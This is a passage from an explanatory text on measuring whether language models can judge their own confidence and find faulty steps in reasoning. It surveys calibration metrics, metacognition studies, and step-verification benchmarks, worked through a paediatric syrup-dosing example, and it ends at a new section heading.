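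A model that knew how difficult each question was would still need to know how much more reasoning would help. For example, it might have three dosing questions and one spare pass. Its chance of answering correctly is 98% for the first, 50% for the second and 2% for the third, which lacks the child's weight. Another pass would raise these chances by 0.5, 12 and 0 percentage points, respectively. A rule that gives the hardest question the most effort would use the pass on the third, although more reasoning cannot supply the missing weight. A rule based on the value of computation would use it on the second and leave the third for someone who can weigh the child.

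A builder can have code outside the model make this allocation, using measured gains. To measure them, the builder runs the model on several hundred past cases with known answers, first with no extra pass, then with one, then with two, and records how often it is right each time. The builder should separate the results by type of case, because an average gain of 2 points can hide one type that gains 12 points and another that gets worse.

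## Measuring whether a model can tell when its reasoning is wrong

Every rule for stopping, rereading or asking for help relies on some sign that the current answer may be wrong. A system that rereads the label whenever its confidence drops below 80% will catch the 2.25 ml error only if its confidence in that chain of reasoning is that low. Tests of such a system therefore need to measure whether confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and whether low confidence changes what the model does.

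### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. It states a percentage or picks a phrase such as "highly likely", either along with its answer or in a second call that includes the answer. This adds few tokens and works with any model, but the stated confidence is also generated text. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that models, like people, tend to be overconfident, and that models seem reluctant to express uncertainty. They suggest that training may teach models the confident style that people prefer.

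Token probabilities give a confidence score that the model does not have to put into words. If a question has options A to D, a program can read off the probability of the chosen letter with almost no extra computation. Not every provider releases these figures. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, could not get them for GPT-5 or Opus 4.1. In open-ended answers, the probability is spread over many wordings of the same thing, so researchers often ask the model in a separate call whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true". In a long trace, tokens can also have a high probability despite an earlier error. Once the faulty dosing chain contains "270 ÷ 120", the tokens "2.25" follow almost automatically, so their high probability reflects the division and not whether the model read the label correctly.

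Measuring agreement across samples avoids that problem, but ten samples take ten times the computation of one. The program runs the question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of runs that reach the same answer as the measure of confidence. Steyvers and Peters point out that this resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that occur to them agree. The method exposes occasional slips, but it gives high confidence to a mistake that the model makes consistently. If nine runs out of ten take 120 mg as the content of one millilitre, the wrong dose gets a confidence of 90%.

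A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Training one requires those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so outside users can't train probes on most commercial models. Once trained, a probe takes very little compute to run. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something that only accompanies correctness in the training set, such as the topic of the question.

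Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, though the comparison they cite dates from 2024. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found the same in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, on factual multiple-choice questions (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026).

### Why calibration is not enough

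Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × | accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ |,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the total. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 40 right, then 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the error is 5 points.

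Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives 80% confidence every time. Model B gives 95% confidence on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero. But if a hospital pharmacist can review only 20 of the answers, A's confidence scores don't help choose which ones. A random choice catches about 4 of A's 20 errors and leaves about 16. With B, the pharmacist reviews the 20 answers with 20% confidence, catches 16 errors and leaves 4.

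A and B differ in metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A has the same confidence in every answer, so all pairs tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For B, the right answer has higher confidence in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of pairs and ties in another 23%, so its AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875.

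A model can also have perfect sensitivity and poor calibration, for example if it gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Those numbers would mislead anyone who read them as probabilities, and they would distort any calculation of the value of computation. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sensitivity, however. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's raw scores by 4.1 before its confidence matched its accuracy. If one of two options has a raw score 8.2 higher than the other, this division lowers the model's confidence in it from 99.97% to 88%. Such rescaling hardly changes how answers rank by confidence, so it would not help model A.

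### Allowing for skill at the task

When a task is easy for a model, judging its own answers is usually easy too, because both draw on the same evidence. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect greater skill at the task rather than better self-assessment. Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring the metacognition of AI* that nearly all earlier studies of language models do not separate the two. They recommend a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from bias.

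In one of their tasks, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. Its skill is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, *d*′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

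Meta-*d*′ puts the confidence ratings on the same scale as *d*′. It is the *d*′ at which an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind each answer to rate confidence, would produce the observed ratings. A program estimates it by finding the value that makes those ratings most probable. The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. A ratio of 1 means the model uses all the available evidence when rating its confidence. A ratio of 0.7 means its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal observer with 70% of the model's *d*′.

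Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 at its default reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with its thinking mode off, and Mistral Medium. The models had to find deleted words, judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and judge whether it came from speech or writing, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. The methods section lists 20,000 sentences for the sentiment task and 10,000 for each of the others. A caption lists a tenth as many, but the narrow error ranges fit the larger numbers. The table shows the M-ratio, with *d*′ in brackets.

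| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (3.24) | 0.69 (3.24) | 0.90 (3.27) |
| Spoken or written | 0.87 (2.31) | 0.65 (2.52) | 0.77 (2.30) |
| Deleted word | 0.83 (2.84) | 0.71 (1.26) | 0.69 (1.24) |

All three models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones to a useful degree, but all fell short of the ideal. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's meta-*d*′ was 2.35 and DeepSeek's was 0.89, but most of that gap came from GPT-5's greater skill at finding the missing word. The difference in M-ratio, which corrects for skill, was too uncertain to count as practically significant. On the sentiment task, where the models were equally skilled, GPT-5 and Mistral clearly assessed themselves better than DeepSeek. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69 between tasks, so a model that assesses itself well on one kind of question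 may do worse on another. The tasks involved quick judgements about single sentences, and the figures might differ for a dosing calculation or a diagnosis.

The M-ratio is more useful for improving a model than for choosing one. A developer can use it to see how much evidence the confidence ratings leave unused. But a hospital that reviews doubtful answers cares about how many errors remain after the review, and a skilled model with a mediocre ratio may well leave fewer than a less skilled model with a higher one. The measure also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, and recent work disputes that it is fully independent of a model's skill and its general tendency to be confident. Liu and colleagues describe alternatives that make fewer such assumptions and calculate how much information the ratings carry about correctness.

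The rating scale can also affect the result. Servajean and Servajean, citing a study by Dai, note that changing the number of levels on the confidence scale, for example from 0–10 to 0–20, can alter metacognitive efficiency, the property that the M-ratio measures. On the deleted-word task, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels. Testers should therefore choose one scale before comparing models and measure again if they change it.

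Longer reasoning could raise accuracy while making confidence less informative. In Ackerman's tests, models in thinking mode tended to put nearly all the probability on one option, even when the settings allowed variation, which left little uncertainty to guide their decisions. This evidence covers only token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. However, Kumaran and colleagues cite work by Yoon and colleagues in which step-by-step prompting improved calibration in ordinary models. Both findings could be true, because calibration can improve without any gain in sensitivity. Suppose that, with extra reasoning, model B got 90 of 100 answers right but gave 90% confidence every time. It would still be perfectly calibrated, but reviewing 20 answers would leave about 8 errors, twice as many as before.

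### From doubt to a different action

A confidence score may separate right from wrong and still have no influence on what the model does. Servajean and Servajean tested for such an influence by changing the stakes. They dropped the confidence rating and used three prompts, one for each of the two possible answers that described it as high-risk, and one that mentioned no risk. A cautious model should demand more evidence before it gives the risky answer. The criterion *c* measures this:

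*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

A criterion of 0 means no leaning towards either answer. GPT-5 moved in the cautious direction in every comparison. On the deleted-word task, its criterion was −0.03 with no mention of risk, and −1.43 or 0.77 depending on which answer was risky. The other two models usually moved in that direction too, but often by much less. On the sentiment task, DeepSeek's criterion moved only from 0.21 to 0.14 or 0.31. Each of these two models also had one case with no significant change.

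A model could produce such a shift by giving the risky answer less often regardless of the evidence, but *d*′ should then fall. For example, if the model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% withdraws a fifth of its "altered" answers at random, the rates become 67% and 13%, and *d*′ drops from 2 to about 1.6. If it instead withdraws the answers with the weakest evidence, *d*′ can stay at 2. In the experiments, *d*′ did not change significantly in 19 of 27 comparisons, and only four changes were large enough to matter in practice, so the caution mostly followed the evidence. But three of those four changes involved GPT-5 and reached 41% on the deleted-word task, which makes its largest shifts the hardest to interpret.

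Kumaran and colleagues looked for the cause of such behaviour inside the model. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first round the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded both token probabilities and stated confidence. In the second round the models could abstain by choosing a fifth option. Because the researchers measured confidence before the models could abstain, the scores did not simply reflect the decision to abstain.

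GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia or the strongest feature of the question's wording. This makes it unlikely that the model was only avoiding questions that looked hard. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although token probabilities were the better predictor of correctness.

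To get stronger causal evidence, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They selected 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the activations just before the answer in each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model worked on 500 new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these questions. At the strongest settings, abstention fell to 7.0% in one direction and rose to 66.5% in the other. The questions stayed the same, so their wording cannot explain the change in abstention.

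It is less certain that the researchers changed only confidence. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the vector they added may partly encode how strongly the model leans towards abstaining. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the abstention decision itself. A vector built from the first round, when Gemma had no option to abstain, would be a cleaner test.

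In the last part of the study, the researchers prompted the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold as written. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although it should always have answered. Gemma hardly reacted to the original prompt, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings. A prompt such as "answer only if you are 80% sure" may therefore make a model more cautious without making 80% its actual cutoff. The answers were single tokens with no reasoning trace, so we cannot tell from this study whether confidence also leads a model to recheck a step in a longer chain.

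### Games that need no self-report

Ackerman adapted two tests from research on animals, which cannot describe their doubts and can only act on them. In the Delegate Game, the model receives a record of how a teammate, and sometimes the model itself, did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. The aim is the highest team score, and remarks about uncertainty don't add to it.

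Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it chose not to answer those it tended to get wrong. Since a model might only be recognising that a question looks hard, he controlled for topic, question length and human difficulty ratings, and for some models also for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Earlier correctness is a noisy measure of the information a model could have about itself, so he also used the spread of its token probabilities over the options. The correlation between this spread and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better.

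Surface cues often predicted the decision at least as well as these internal signals did. Several models chose to pass more often on factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. The controls cannot exclude every cue. A model might have learned in training which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, and this would help it in the game even if it did not monitor its current answer.

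The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered and learns that its answer was wrong, but doesn't see that answer. It must work out what it would have said and choose something else. Since models often change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, in which he told the model that its earlier response had been lost in transmission. At best, models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. He then checked whether guessing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise could explain their success. On both multiple-choice sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded in a way that none of these explained.

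### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a display that tracks their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, built a version for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The prompt contained up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's activations, which a program measured along one chosen direction. The researchers then set three tasks:

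1. The model predicts the label of a new sentence.
2. It writes a sentence of its own that produces a given label.
3. It shifts its activations towards a given label while the researchers supply the sentence.

The models managed all three to some extent. They did best when the direction matched the difference between moral and immoral, and their control was much weaker when they could not choose the words. Their control was also imprecise, because a prompt aimed at one of the main directions usually moved the activations along it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

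Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the models may not have needed access to their own activations. Anyone who reads a list of kind acts labelled 1 and cruel acts labelled 0 can guess what to write next. Supplying the sentence does not remove the problem, because the model may still be planning a kind sentence of its own, which its activations would reflect.

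In their own experiment, Aoki and colleagues had the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave it a score from 0 to 100 after each, with the instruction to maximise the score. The prompt never revealed how the score was set. In one condition, higher readings from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth earned higher scores. In another, lower readings did, and in a third the scores were random. On the sentiment sentences, readings from a middle layer of the network rose in all three conditions, so a rise alone is not evidence that the model controlled them. They therefore tested whether the final readings, and the model's own description of the sentence, differed between the first two conditions.

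Across four models, 45 of 120 tests gave positive results, which is more than chance would produce, but every effect was small. Sentiment sentences accounted for 24 of the 45. True and false statements, which are the closest to a model's judgement of its own answers, gave only 8 positive results in 40 tests. Success on this task would be good evidence that a model can steer its internal states, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the task is hard and a model might have an ability that 50 scores do not bring out.

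Reporting an internal state may be easier than changing it. In an experiment described in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state and checked whether its report of that state changed too. A report based only on patterns in the text should have stayed the same. The reports did change, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

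### Information that goes unused

In Ji-An and colleagues' reporting task, the models predicted their labels significantly worse than an ideal observer would. The activations therefore contained information that the models could not fully report.

GPT-4o's abstentions show a similar gap. The model used its confidence to decide when to abstain, as Kumaran and colleagues claim, but it used it badly. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, yet abstaining on more than half the questions only raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 69.1% on those it still answered. By a rough calculation, about 94% of the 434 most confident answers would have been right, assuming the first-round scores for right and wrong answers formed two bell curves with that AUROC.

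Most models in the Delegate Game also made poor use of the information they had. A player that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should be able to raise the team's accuracy above that of either member alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. In most cases, the team would have scored higher by giving every question to the better player.

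Gemma's problem is different, because its token probabilities barely separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.62). Making better use of them would therefore achieve little. A probe on its activations just before the answer did no better (0.59). Another probe might find more, but this one gave no sign that the activations hold information about correctness that the token probabilities miss.

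A builder should measure the AUROC of each available score on past cases before deciding what to do with low confidence. If a score separates right answers from wrong ones well, ordinary code can apply the threshold more reliably than a model prompted to do so. If no score does, the system needs information from outside the model's judgement, such as a second reading of the label on the bottle.

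## Finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning

A pharmacist who sees a low confidence score knows that 2.25 ml may be the wrong dose, but she doesn't know which step went wrong. To find it, she or a program can work through the reasoning trace as follows:

1. Split the trace into steps, each of which makes one complete move.
2. Judge each step against the question and the steps before it.
3. Stop at the first step that fails.
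4. Explain the fault precisely enough for someone else to confirm it.

In the faulty dosing chain, step 1 passes because 18 × 15 is 270. Step 2 fails because the label gives 120 mg per 5 ml, but the step treats 120 mg as the amount in 1 ml. The comment "The volume looks too small" would also be true, but it would not show what to fix.

Splitting the trace takes some care, because a checker that receives the whole dosing calculation as a single step can report only that this step is wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and found that language models divide their work unevenly. Some solutions had a break after every fragment, and others put several steps into one long paragraph. The researchers had another language model insert new breaks and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the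 process.

Step 3 shows why the procedure stops at the first error. It divides 270 by 120, which is correct given step 2 but wrong given the label, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it is an error. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error to avoid such disputes. However, a later, unrelated mistake then goes unreported until someone fixes the first one and repeats the check.

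### Detecting, locating and explaining an error

A checker may reject 2.25 ml but pick the wrong step, or pick step 2 for a bad reason. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-GSM8K*, score these abilities separately. Their benchmark has 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, all written by MetaMath-7B, a small mathematics model. Slightly more than half are wrong. The checker must name the first wrong step, and its explanation counts only if the verdict and the step are right. A weighted sum combines the three results:

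MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × located + *w*₃ × explained.

"Located" is the share of wrong solutions for which the checker names the right step, and "explained" is the share for which it also gives the right reason. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here TP is the number of sound solutions the checker passes, TN the number of faulty ones it rejects, FP the number of faulty ones it passes and FN the number of sound ones it rejects. A checker scores 1 if all its verdicts are correct, and about 0 if it guesses or passes everything.

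Zeng and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.1 and kept the set that separated the models' scores the most. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce their published scores. For GPT-4 Turbo, 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 50.5. A checker with perfect verdicts that never located an error would score 20 out of 100. Such a checker might still be enough for a hospital that sends every suspicious dose to a pharmacist. Anyone building a checker should therefore look at the three parts of the score separately.

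| Model | Faulty solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected | Error located | Error also explained | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.0% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 38.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.8% | 30.5% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 |
| o1-mini | 95.6% | 6.7% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.2 |
| o1-preview | 96.8% | 10.7% | 68.3% | 65.7% | 70.7 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is useful. The largest drop is between rejecting a solution and locating its error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 92% of the faulty solutions but found the faulty step in barely half of those. When it found the step, it nearly always gave an acceptable reason.

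The figures for explanations are probably too high, because GPT-4 Turbo also graded them. The researchers compared its grades with those of human experts and found that it had accepted 218 of 626 wrong explanations (35%) but rejected only 8% of the right ones.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 5,975 solutions in medicine, biology, physics, chemistry, logic and coding as well as mathematics, using the same scoring formula. Many models that could answer the questions struggled to find errors in given solutions. o1-preview scored far higher than the others. A model's skill at solving problems is therefore a poor guide to its skill at checking solutions. On MR-GSM8K, several models specially trained for mathematics scored close to zero, partly because they kept solving the problem when the prompt told them to grade a solution.

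BIG-Bench Mistake covers symbolic reasoning and has 2,186 examples from five tasks, according to Zeng and colleagues. Tyen and colleagues, who built it, state their main finding in the title of a paper cited by Ma and colleagues, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. The finding fits the gap in the table, though it also concerns older models. Where it still holds, developers gain more from improving how a model finds the faulty step than from improving how it then revises its reasoning.

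### Training a verifier or prompting a model

Developers can prompt a general language model to check each step, or train a smaller model to do this. A trained step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, gives each step a score. The first step to score below a threshold, such as 0.5, counts as the error. This takes much less computation than generating a written critique, but the verifier does not explain its scores.

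ProcessBench compares the two approaches on problems that range from grade school to mathematical olympiads. Its score is

F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of faulty solutions for which the checker names the right step and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that manages 90% on one and 10% on the other scores only 18. The table gives some of the results, multiplied by 100. "Hardest set" is Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

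| Checker | Grade school | Hardest set | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained verifier, 7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, trained verifier, 7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
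| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ and o1-mini, did best, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of prompted models to the reasoning they can do before each verdict. But size matters as well. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where training on human labels nearly tripled the score of the same small model. (Skywork's grade-school result is flattering, because the researchers chose its threshold to give the best score on that set.)

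Much of the difference between the verifiers comes from their labels. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Math-Shepherd estimates how often a model reaches the known right answer when it continues from a given step. In the dosing problem, perhaps nine of ten continuations from step 1 would reach 11.25 ml, compared with one of ten from the faulty step 2. The method would then label step 1 good and step 2 bad.

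Zheng and colleagues see two problems with such labels. The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit steps written by other models. They also rest on the assumption that a chain that reaches the right answer got there by sound steps, which is often false on hard problems.

Planting errors in correct solutions is another way to get labels with little human work. For MR-GSM8K, researchers had GPT-4 insert a mistake at a random step of a correct solution, and experts judged over 90% of the results accurate. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 9,000 examples, 5,000 of them faulty. The model located 21% of the errors in real solutions and explained 6%, and it accepted only 32% of the correct solutions. Training on planted errors therefore helped this model little, but such errors are useful for testing a checker because the tester knows where each one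 is.

Good labels are still scarce in newer work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a training method that beat an ordinary supervised verifier by 9.2% on ProcessBench under the same conditions. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained with additional large-scale step-level supervision, scored highest overall. A verifier trained on pseudo-labels, which a program supplies in place of human judgements, scored very low.

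### Who should do the checking

The easiest option is to ask the model, in the same context, to look over what it has just written. But "120 mg per ml" is still in that context and influences every new token. Zheng and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and 2024 which argue that general language models struggle to find their own reasoning errors without outside feedback. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models also reinforced their errors through flawed reflection.

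A builder can instead give the same model the question and the chain in a fresh context. This removes the rest of the conversation, including any discussion that led to the mistake. But the model is still the same, so if it habitually misreads this kind of label, it may do so again.

A checker may do better if it solves the problem before it sees the chain. The experts who annotated ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics, yet they hesitated over a solution when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference answers. A checker that has already reached 11.25 ml has a similar advantage, because it can compare its own solution with the chain and see that they diverge at step 2. But if the checker also gets 2.25 ml, the matching answers will make the chain look correct.

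A different model may have different habits. The scores reported above for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the o1 models all come from judging solutions that other models wrote. Those other models were also mostly weaker, some with only 1.5 billion parameters. The scores therefore probably overstate how well o1-mini would find mistakes in its own work or in that of an equally capable model.

They also cannot show whether a model overlooks errors in its own text that it would catch in someone else's. A tester can check this by having models A and B each review faulty chains written by both. If both models catch 60% of A's errors and 80% of B's, A's errors are harder to spot. If each catches 60% of its own errors and 80% of the other's, each is worse at finding errors in its own work. The tester can then show a model the same chain twice, once as its own earlier answer and once as someone else's. Any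 difference in the results would come from the supposed authorship, since the text is identical.

Two models can also miss the same errors because they learned from similar text. Suppose each misses 20% of faulty chains. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same chain only 4% of the time, but if the same faults mislead both, the figure could be as high as 20%. A builder should therefore count the past errors that both checkers missed, because multiplying their separate error rates would underestimate how often both fail.

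### Calculators, code and proof checkers

Zeng and colleagues found that many models tested on MR-GSM8K overlooked errors in arithmetic, and some mishandled units, for example by adding a speed of 5 km/h to a time of 3 hours. These failures are a good argument for checking calculations with a program, which can recompute every equation in a trace and reject sums of quantities with incompatible units.

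The faulty dosing chain could pass both tests, because its units are as consistent as its arithmetic. A tool that takes its numbers from the chain will repeat the misread label, so the program should take them from the original record:

volume = (18 kg × 15 mg/kg) × 5 ml ÷ 120 mg = 11.25 ml.

It can also work backwards from the proposed volume to the dose and compare that with what the child needs. Someone still has to copy the label into the program correctly, but a second person can check four numbers quickly.

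Proof checkers such as Lean apply the same principle to mathematics. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, which makes them far stricter than any language model. However, they can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Software tests have a similar limitation, since they find only the faults that the test cases trigger.

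### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a hospital runs a checker on 1,000 chains of reasoning, of which 50 are flawed. The checker catches 80% of the flawed chains and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It raises 40 real alarms (50 × 0.80) and 95 false ones (950 × 0.10), so about 30% of its 135 alarms are real. It misses the other 10 flawed chains, which are among the 865 that pass. A chain that passes therefore has a 1.2% chance of being flawed, down from 5% before the check.

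This checker would look good on a benchmark, scoring 85 on ProcessBench, close to o1-mini's 88, if its real alarms also named the right step. But about 65% of the solutions in ProcessBench contain an error. In 1,000 chains with that share of errors, the same checker would raise about 522 real alarms and 35 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be real. Only the proportion of flawed chains differs between the two cases.

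The false-alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 chains were flawed, then at the rates measured on MR-GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo would catch 46 of them and raise about 290 false alarms, so 14% of its alarms would be real. o1-mini would catch only two more flawed chains, but 43% of its alarms would be real.

A second checker can reduce either the false alarms or the misses. The next table assumes that both checkers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

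| Rule | Flawed chains caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 of 50 | 95 | 30% |
| Alarm only if both object | 32 of 50 | about 10 | 77% |
| Alarm if either objects | 48 of 50 | about 181 | 21% |

If the second checker always gives the same verdicts as the first, every row will match the first row and the hospital gains nothing from running the second checker. Otherwise, the choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm prompts a one-minute look at the label, 181 false alarms may be acceptable, but if it makes the system revise the chain automatically, each false alarm risks making a sound answer worse.

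The prompt can change how often a model accepts sound solutions and how often it rejects faulty ones, so a builder should measure both rates with the exact prompt the system will use. On MR-GSM8K, adding three worked examples to the prompt, two of correct solutions and one of a wrong solution, raised the share of sound solutions that Claude 3 Haiku accepted from 70% to 99%, but lowered the share of faulty solutions it rejected from 52% to 8%. Most other models also became more lenient, and further tests linked the change to the mix of correct and wrong examples.

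### Right answers from wrong steps

A chain of reasoning can contain a serious error and still reach the right answer. Suppose a child needs a single 270 mg dose of a syrup that contains 120 mg per 5 ml. A model misreads the concentration as 120 mg per ml, gets 2.25 ml, and then multiplies by 5 because it assumes the child needs five doses. The result, 11.25 ml, happens to be the correct single dose. If the pharmacy switches to a syrup with 120 mg per 10 ml, the same reasoning again gives 11.25 ml, which is half of the 22.5 ml the child needs.

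Zheng and colleagues found that solutions with correct final answers are more likely to contain a faulty step when the problems are harder. The share that did was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the competition problems in the MATH dataset, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models of 2024, so a current model may do better on the same problems. The trend appeared in all of those models, however, and none had a much higher rate than the others.

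A chain of reasoning can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. The easiest way to evaluate a checker, treating every chain with a right answer as sound, is therefore unreliable. In Omni-MATH, 259 of the 500 solutions with right answers contained an error. A perfect checker would flag all 259, and this method would count each flag as a false alarm. Training that rewards only right answers has a related weakness, because it also reinforces the faulty steps that led to some of them.

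Benchmarks do not fully agree on what counts as a bad step. Zheng and colleagues include any invalid deduction, unwarranted assumption or missing justification. In MR-Ben, the first error is a step that makes the correct result unreachable. That definition is hard to apply to a chain that reaches the correct result anyway, although MR-Ben's annotators did examine the reasoning behind every correct answer. Zheng and colleagues' stricter definition is safer for a dosing system, because faulty reasoning that gives the right dose for one syrup may give the wrong dose for another.

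### Steps that no program can check

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step grading may not suit subjects such as sociology or the humanities, where an argument seldom divides into separate steps. It suits medicine only in part. MR-Ben includes 828 medical solutions, but they answer multiple-choice questions with an answer key, which a doctor reviewing a live case doesn't have.

Suppose the dosing trace starts with the diagnosis: "The child has a fever and a red eardrum. This is probably a bacterial infection. An antibiotic is worth giving now." A program can compare the first sentence with the patient's record. The other two depend on clinical judgement, and competent doctors may disagree about them. Experts often disagree even in mathematics. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed on a verdict. The first three experts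 agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that it kept.

A builder can sort the steps by how each one can be checked. Code can check the arithmetic, a formulary can confirm the dose per kilogram, and the patient's record can confirm the fever. A clinician then has fewer steps to check and can concentrate on the diagnosis and on whether the treatment suits this child.

An omission is harder to catch because every written step can pass the check even when a necessary step is missing. If the trace never mentions the child's allergies, a step-by-step checker will find nothing to reject. The checker needs a list of what every trace must cover, such as whether the child has an allergy and whether the dose is below the daily maximum. Clinicians have to write that list, since a model that left the allergy out of its reasoning may also leave it off the list.

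When a checker is tested on steps that require judgement, two clinicians should independently mark the same sample before they see the checker's verdicts. If the clinicians agree on 80% of the steps, a checker that agrees with each of them on 80% is about as consistent with them as they are with each other. Finding out whether the checker is right more often than the clinicians would take other evidence, such as what later happened to the patients.

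## Correcting an answer without spoiling correct ones

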